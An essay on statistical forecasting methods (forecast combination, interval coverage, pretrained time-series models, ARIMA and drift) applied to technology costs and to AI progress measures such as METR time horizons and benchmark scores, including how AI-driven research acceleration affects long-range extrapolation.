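If two methods are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, which is plausible when both use the same data, averaging their forecasts reduces the typical error by 5%. If one method is worse, the average may not be more accurate than the better method. For example, with standard errors of 10 and 12 and the same correlation, the average has a standard error of 10.4. Averaging is still useful to a forecaster who doesn't know in advance which method will do better.

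MOFC's *M1 competition*, a summary by the organisers of the M competitions, lists among its main findings that combinations were more accurate, on average, than the methods they combined. On the M3 data, averaging ETS and ARIMA forecasts reduced the sMAPE to 12.8%, from 13.1% and 13.6% for the two methods separately. Of the 17 most accurate methods in M4, 12 were combinations, mostly of statistical methods.

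Choosing the weights statistically can undo the gain from combining forecasts. In M1, a plain average of six methods did better than a combination of the same six with weights based on their past errors, probably because estimating weights adds error, just as estimating extra ARIMA coefficients does. Gardner criticized even the plain average in the M1 commentaries, noting that Holt's method had consistently lower squared errors because two of the six averaged methods occasionally missed by a wide margin. The choice of methods to combine therefore needs some care when one huge error matters more to a planner than many small ones.

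### How often 95% intervals contained the outcome

The standard prediction intervals are too narrow. In the 2002 paper that introduced the automatic ETS procedure, Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues found that its nominal 95% intervals contained only 71% to 87% of outcomes in competition data. At the low end, outcomes fell outside the interval almost six times as often as they should have. In Farmer and Lafond's hindcasts of technology costs, squared errors were about twice the predicted size, which implies a similar shortfall in coverage.

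The M4 organizers asked entrants for 95% intervals as well as single forecasts. The two most accurate entries did well on both, with intervals that contained about 95% and 96% of outcomes. Both teams had tuned their intervals on held-out data instead of relying on a formula that treats the fitted model as true. M4's 100,000 series provided plenty of past errors for this tuning, but a forecaster with one yearly series has to use errors from similar series, as Farmer and Lafond did when they pooled errors across technologies.

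### Pretrained forecasting models

Since about 2023, developers have trained large neural networks on huge collections of time series and used them to forecast new series without fitting them to those series. Amazon's Chronos-2 and Google's TimesFM 2.5 are well-known examples. The user supplies the recent history, and the model returns a forecast within seconds.

Wen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LiveHouse-TS*, tested eight such models and four classical baselines on data that did not exist when the models made their forecasts. The test lasted about a month in mid-2026 and used ten sets of data, mainly frequent measurements such as temperature, river flow and air pollution. These are average ranks among the 12 methods, where lower is better:

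| Method | Squared error | Percentage error | Whole distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moirai 2.0 | 4.70 | 3.70 | 2.30 |
| TimesFM 2.5 | 3.30 | 3.85 | 9.20 |
| Chronos-2 | 3.80 | 4.90 | 7.25 |
| ARIMA | 7.45 | 8.70 | 8.70 |
| ETS | 8.00 | 9.80 | 9.45 |
| Seasonal naive | 9.00 | 10.35 | 10.00 |

The last column uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which is better when the forecast distribution is narrow and puts high probability near the outcome.

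For single forecasts, the best pretrained models clearly beat ARIMA and ETS. But ARIMA had the lower squared error in 41% of its pairwise comparisons, and one pretrained model, Toto 1.0, ranked below all four baselines on that measure. ETS ranked slightly below a plain moving average, which suggests these were not the strongest versions of the classical methods.

ARIMA was slightly ahead of TimesFM 2.5 on CRPS, but this is a weak basis for preferring it. Wen and colleagues attribute the low CRPS ranks of TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 to changes in the data over time. Another possible cause is the scoring, because their benchmark treats a single-number forecast as completely certain. If the benchmark did not receive TimesFM's full output, that rule would explain why TimesFM had the best point forecasts but nearly the worst distributions. In the same study's weekly CRPS rankings for weeks 27 to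 30 of 2026, TimesFM 2.5 and Chronos-2 were among the models that alternated in first place.

A live test avoids a problem with older benchmarks, which is that a pretrained model may have seen the test data during training, in which case its accuracy partly reflects memorization. Wen and colleagues note that the Monash archive, a public collection of forecasting data that includes series from M1, M3 and M4, became a common source of training data. Leakage can also be indirect. A model trained on hundreds of economic series that run through 2009 has learned that many of them fell that year, even if the test series was not among them. An ARIMA model fitted only to data up to 2007 does not have that information.

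Qiao, Pan and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the risk of leakage with a benchmark called TIME, which uses 50 datasets that earlier benchmarks had rarely or never included. On TIME, Chronos-2 had the best CRPS among the models also tested on LiveHouse-TS, as it did on two older benchmarks. Leakage therefore probably does not explain why Chronos-2 beats other pretrained models. Leakage could still exaggerate the lead of pretrained models over classical methods such as ARIMA, which cannot benefit from it because they are not pretrained.

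### Whether the results apply to technology series

The closest match to technology data in the competitions is M4's set of 23,000 yearly series, which Moudiki (2025) also uses to test extensions of Theta. Half of them have 29 observations or fewer, and the forecasts run six years ahead:

| Method | sMAPE | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| M4 winner | 13.2% | 2.98 |
| Theta | 14.6% | 3.38 |
| Damped trend | 15.2% | 3.38 |
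| Automatic ARIMA | 15.2% | 3.40 |
| Holt | 16.4% | 3.55 |
| Naive | 16.3% | 3.97 |

Projecting some of the trend clearly helped, more so than projecting all of it. However, M4 covered demographic, financial, industrial, macroeconomic, company-level and other series, many with trends that fade or reverse, whereas a technology forecaster usually starts with a series that has been improving for decades. The M4 benchmarks also left out the random walk with drift, the method with the best record on technology costs, so its results can't be used to estimate how much a longer average of past growth would have improved on Holt's latest trend.

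The six-year horizon also favours damping. Suppose the logarithm of a cost has been falling by 0.10 a year and continues to do so. A damped forecast with $\phi$ = 0.9 is 20% too high after six years, but more than three times the actual cost after 20. Theta, which halves the drift, gives a forecast that is 65% too high after ten years. A modest gain in accuracy from damping at six years does not justify the same damping at 20, and none of the competitions tested horizons that long.

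Pretrained models have a similar tendency. In *Foundations without Fundamentals*, Ghoroghchian, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested Chronos-2, Moirai and Toto on artificial series with obvious continuations, including exponential growth. All three forecast too little growth, and their forecasts leaned towards the historical average. Further training on exponential series cut Chronos-2's percentage errors on them by more than half, but training on all 28 types of series helped only slightly. Taking the logarithm of the data first may be a simpler remedy, since it turns exponential growth into a straight line, which Chronos-2 forecast well. Ghoroghchian and colleagues did not test this on technology data.

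Technology forecasters have too few series to settle these questions easily with their own competition. Suppose one method's error is 5% lower than another's on average, but the difference varies between series with a standard deviation of 50 percentage points. A forecaster would need 400 independent series for that gap to equal two standard errors. With Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, the standard error would be about 7 points, which is larger than the gap. The large competitions can help a forecaster discard elaborate order searches and overly narrow intervals, but the amount of trend to project has to come from evidence about the technology or similar ones.

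## Applying the methods to measures of AI progress

One widely used measure of AI progress is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates it for ten models on a set of machine-learning problems. The estimates rise from 24 minutes for a June 2023 version of GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The gaps between releases range from one to nine months.

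ARIMA and Holt's method need evenly spaced data, so the ten models can be converted to a quarterly series by taking the best result to date at the end of each quarter. This gives 12 values and 11 changes, but four of the changes are zero because no model on the list came out in those quarters. An ARIMA program would treat the zeros as real pauses in progress, though they may only reflect release schedules. A random walk with drift can be fitted without this conversion. If shocks accumulate evenly over time, the estimated drift is the total change in the logarithm of the horizon divided by the time between the first and last points. The horizon doubled 6.6 times in 32 months, or once every 4.9 months. The exponential curve that *WeirdML Time Horizons* fits to all ten models gives a doubling time of 4.8 months, with an interval of 3.8 to 5.8.

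Each point is also an estimate with its own error, and a model is more likely to set a record if its estimate is too high. Suppose two models are equally capable and the errors in their log horizons are independent, with a standard deviation of 0.37. The higher of the two log estimates is then too high by an average of 0.21, which corresponds to a horizon about 23% too long. A constant bias would barely affect the drift, but this bias grows as more models compete for the record.

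Measurement error also changes which ARIMA model is appropriate. If one value is too high, the change before it is too large and the change after it is too small. A random walk measured with such errors is an ARIMA(0,1,1) with a negative $\theta_1$. When the measurement errors have the same variance as the shocks, $\theta_1$ is −0.38, which corresponds to smoothing the level with an $\alpha$ of 0.62. Unlike a forecast of technology costs, a forecast from noisy AI measurements should therefore start from a smoothed level instead of the latest record.

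### Scores that cannot exceed 100%

On many AI tests, the score is the percentage of questions a model answers correctly. Suppose the best scores at the end of three successive years are 60%, 75% and 88%. The average rise is 14 percentage points a year, so a random walk with drift forecasts 102% for the fourth year.

As with adoption shares, the remedy is to model the log-odds, $\ln(y/(1-y))$, where $y$ is the score as a fraction. The three scores become 0.41, 1.10 and 1.99, an average step of 0.79. One more step gives 2.79, and converting back gives

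$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-2.79}} = 0.94$$

The forecast is 94%, and another step gives 97%. Prediction intervals calculated on this scale also stay below 100%.

The transformation assumes that a perfect score is possible. If 5% of the answer key is wrong, a flawless model scores about 95%, and the forecaster should use $\ln(y/(0.95-y))$, which gives a forecast of 92% for next year. A multiple-choice test also has a floor, since guessing among four options earns 25%.

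Log-odds also magnify measurement error near the cap. With 100 questions, a true score of 88% has a standard error of 3.2 points, or 0.31 in log-odds. At 98%, the standard error falls to 1.4 points but rises to 0.71 in log-odds, almost as large as a year's progress in the example. An ordinary ARIMA model assumes shocks of constant variance, so it would give too much weight to these last scores, which are the least informative. The series usually ends around this point because developers have moved to a harder test.

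### Extrapolating METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the time horizon partly to put models of very different ability on one scale. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it runs each model several times on tasks whose length for human experts it has measured or estimated. It then fits a curve for the probability $p$ that the model completes a task of length $t$:

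$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a - b\log_2 t$$

The horizon is the length at which $p$ is one half, so $\log_2 t = a/b$. If $a$ is 4.8, $b$ is 0.6 and $t$ is in minutes, the horizon is $2^8$, or 256 minutes, and the model completes 78% of one-hour tasks.

The set of tasks limits how long a horizon can be measured reliably, although the horizon itself has no upper limit. In May 2026 METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Its estimated horizon was about 12 hours, but the 95% interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because so few tasks were left that it could fail.

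METR (2026) puts the doubling time in its original data, published in March 2025 and covering 2019 to 2025, at about seven months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report a doubling time of about 3.6 months and horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks. If the horizon doubles every $D$ months, the forecast for a year later is $27\times2^{12/D}$ hours. The table also includes three doubling times from METR's January 2026 revision:

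| Source of the doubling time | Doubling time | Forecast one year ahead |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, data from 2019 | 7 months | 89 hours |
| January 2026, data from 2019 | 196 days | 98 hours |
| January 2026, data from 2023 | 131 days | 187 hours |
| January 2026, data from 2024 | 89 days | 469 hours |
| November 2026 | 3.6 months | 272 hours |

All five forecasts use the same model, a constant drift in the logarithm. Changing the model affects the forecast less than changing the doubling time. Damping the trend with a $\phi$ of 0.9 per quarter lowers the 89-hour forecast to 68 hours and the 272-hour forecast to 161, whereas switching between the doubling times behind these two forecasts changes the result threefold.

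For technology costs, longer windows gave better forecasts. In the AI data, however, shorter windows give shorter estimated doubling times, as they would if the drift were rising. In that case, a forecast from the full history would be too low. But the shortest window also contains the fewest models, and a single lucky result could distort its estimate the most, so its 469-hour forecast is the least reliable.

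METR gives an interval of 107 to 161 days for the doubling time since 2023. It calculated this interval by resampling tasks and test runs, which accounts for error in measuring each model but not for the chance that progress was unusually fast or slow in those years. That chance is the main source of error in the random-walk formula, so METR's intervals are not enough to determine which window to use.

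METR chose an exponential trend after finding that straight lines and hyperbolic curves fitted the horizons up to March 2025 much worse. It rejected a logistic curve because the data showed no slowdown from which to estimate a ceiling.

### Errors in the points themselves

METR's estimates depend heavily on the choice of tasks. When its January revision enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228, the estimated horizon of the November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6, while that of GPT-5, from August 2025, rose from 138 minutes to 214. Between these two models, the estimated horizon doubled about every five months on the old tasks and about every three and a half months on the new ones. A forecaster who joins results from two sets of tasks therefore needs models tested on both. METR re-tested only 14 of its 33 models, partly because developers had withdrawn some of the older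 ones.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question METR's assumption that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. They let METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AIs determine the shape of this relationship. Difficulty was nearly flat for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes and rose close to linearly elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

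Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out groups of tasks better than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures they tried. Most of the gain came from AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these AIs fell outside METR's 95% intervals. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential, but their result weakens the case for constant drift, which treats every doubling as an equal step. A window that starts with GPT-4 begins inside the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability greatly lengthens the horizon.

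They also warn that longer tasks could contain other flat or steep stretches. A forecast of 272 hours extends the scale far beyond the roughly 30-hour tasks in METR's data. One alternative is to forecast the ability score that their model gives each AI, without converting it to hours. After rescaling, these scores almost exactly match METR's published log horizons, so the published trend may describe ability better than it describes hours of work.

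Human times add another error. Nguyen and Fithian note that 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of a valid measured time. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) carried the uncertainty in these times through to the results. The doubling time never moved by more than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Such an error would leave the drift unchanged, because multiplying every horizon by the same number adds a constant to the logarithms. An error that grew with task length would change the drift. METR could have caused such an error if it hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which it may have done, but ErnestScribbler could not test for this.

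A forecast of the horizon can also overstate how much useful work AI can do. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons at 80% success, converted from a general index of benchmark scores, with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. Some of the internal tasks may have been impossible for anyone, which would lower the measured horizons. But METR describes its own tasks as cleaner than most real work, so shorter horizons on internal work are to be expected. Naam also finds that from June to October 2026, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than the extrapolations, though four months is a short time for comparing growth rates.

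### Checking forecasts against later models

METR's published figures allow a rough hindcast. On its original tasks, the horizon was 5.4 minutes for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 and 56 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025. That is a doubling about every seven months, and a random walk with that drift forecasts about 140 minutes for November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 came out that month with a measured horizon of 289 minutes. The drift forecast was too low by half, and the naive forecast of 56 minutes was too low by four fifths. However, the 95% interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so the measurement is too imprecise to show that the drift forecast was wrong.

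In January 2026, when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, Cotra forecast a median of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of 40. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra went higher because recent growth looked faster. In March, after the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6, Cotra called the January forecast much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours.

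The 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues reported in November is close to Cotra's January forecast and far below the March one, but it cannot show which forecast was better, because the tasks became harder in between. Going from 320 minutes for Opus 4.5 on the January tasks to 27 hours a year later implies a doubling every 5.1 months, slower than the 3.6 months in the November report, and at least part of that difference presumably comes from the harder tasks. Holt's method with a large trend parameter produces the same kind of revision as Cotra made between January and March, since one high and very uncertain value then steepens the whole forecast.

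### Forecasting a fixed model on newer material

In *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026) ran a much larger test of ARIMA and smoothing on AI scores, but they studied how the scores of unchanged models vary as the test material changes from one period to the next. They used 12 datasets of dated material, such as news, patents and medical papers, to test 19 open models, six of which were versions of others with step-by-step reasoning switched on.

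For each model and dataset, the researchers forecast the next year's or month's score from earlier ones. They required at least five years or twelve months of history, and left two datasets out of the monthly test. They repeated the monthly test on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems with public results for 28 models. The mean absolute errors, in percentage points, were:

| Method | Yearly | Monthly | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
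|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |
| Naive (last value) | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Simple smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| ARIMA, chosen by AICc | 2.27 | 1.43 | 10.30 |
| Damped Holt | 2.36 | 1.39 | 8.72 |
| Linear trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |

On yearly data, the naive forecast beat every classical method, and the pretrained Chronos-2 was only 3% better than the naive forecast. On monthly data, simple smoothing cut the naive forecast's error by 21%. Measurement error would produce this difference, because a yearly score usually averages thousands of questions and needs little smoothing, while a monthly score averages fewer and is noisier. ARIMA was less accurate than simple smoothing in all three columns, as expected when a program has to choose the model's orders from short series with little trend.

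The number of models makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because unusually hard questions in one month lower every model's score. Thomas and colleagues separated this shared error from the rest. The naive forecast's monthly error was 20% lower than the historical mean's, but only 3% lower once they removed the shared error. The naive forecast was also worse than the historical mean at picking which model would do best the next month. The LiveCodeBench results cover only twelve target months, so the small differences among the leading methods there mean little.

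These results don't measure progress from one model to the next. A fixed model isn't expected to keep improving, so a flat forecast of its score is sensible. But if the horizon of the best available model doubles every 3.6 months, a flat forecast of it will be too low by a factor of ten after a year.

### Extrapolating the trend or modelling its causes

The argument for extrapolation is that the past trend already reflects growth in the factors that drive progress. Developers used more computing power, hired more researchers and found better training methods throughout the period that METR measured, and a forecast with constant drift assumes that the combined effect of these changes will continue. A model that includes compute and research labour as external variables needs forecasts of both, and their effects are hard to separate in a short series because the two grew together.

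The case against applying these methods to AI progress is that AI now does some of the research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much this had sped up progress at the company. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing research, but EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that it cited no decisive evidence of the cause. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot easily check the conclusion.

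If better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, the drift depends on the level of the series. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, divides this loop into three stages: more capable AI supplies more research labour, which increases total research effort, which produces more capable AI. Davidson thinks the second stage could still weaken if researchers run short of computing power for experiments, although a roughly twofold speed-up has happened without that. Some of the recent acceleration came from progress becoming easier, for example through reinforcement learning, rather than from extra effort. These explanations imply different futures, but a series of horizons cannot distinguish them. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

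How much this matters depends on the horizon of the forecast. Suppose the next doubling from 27 hours takes 3.6 months, and each later one takes 10% less time, the same time or 10% more time than the one before:

| Each doubling takes | After one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% more time | 220 hours | 1,100 hours |
| The same time | 270 hours | 2,700 hours |
| 10% less time | 390 hours | 37,000 hours |

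After one year, the highest forecast is less than twice the lowest, a difference that the error in a single measurement could hide. An explicit model of compute and research labour could therefore improve little on the recent trend, and could easily do worse if its inputs were wrong. After two years, the highest forecast is 34 times the lowest. A forecaster cannot determine which row to use from past horizons alone, so forecasting that far ahead requires evidence about compute, research automation and the limits on each.
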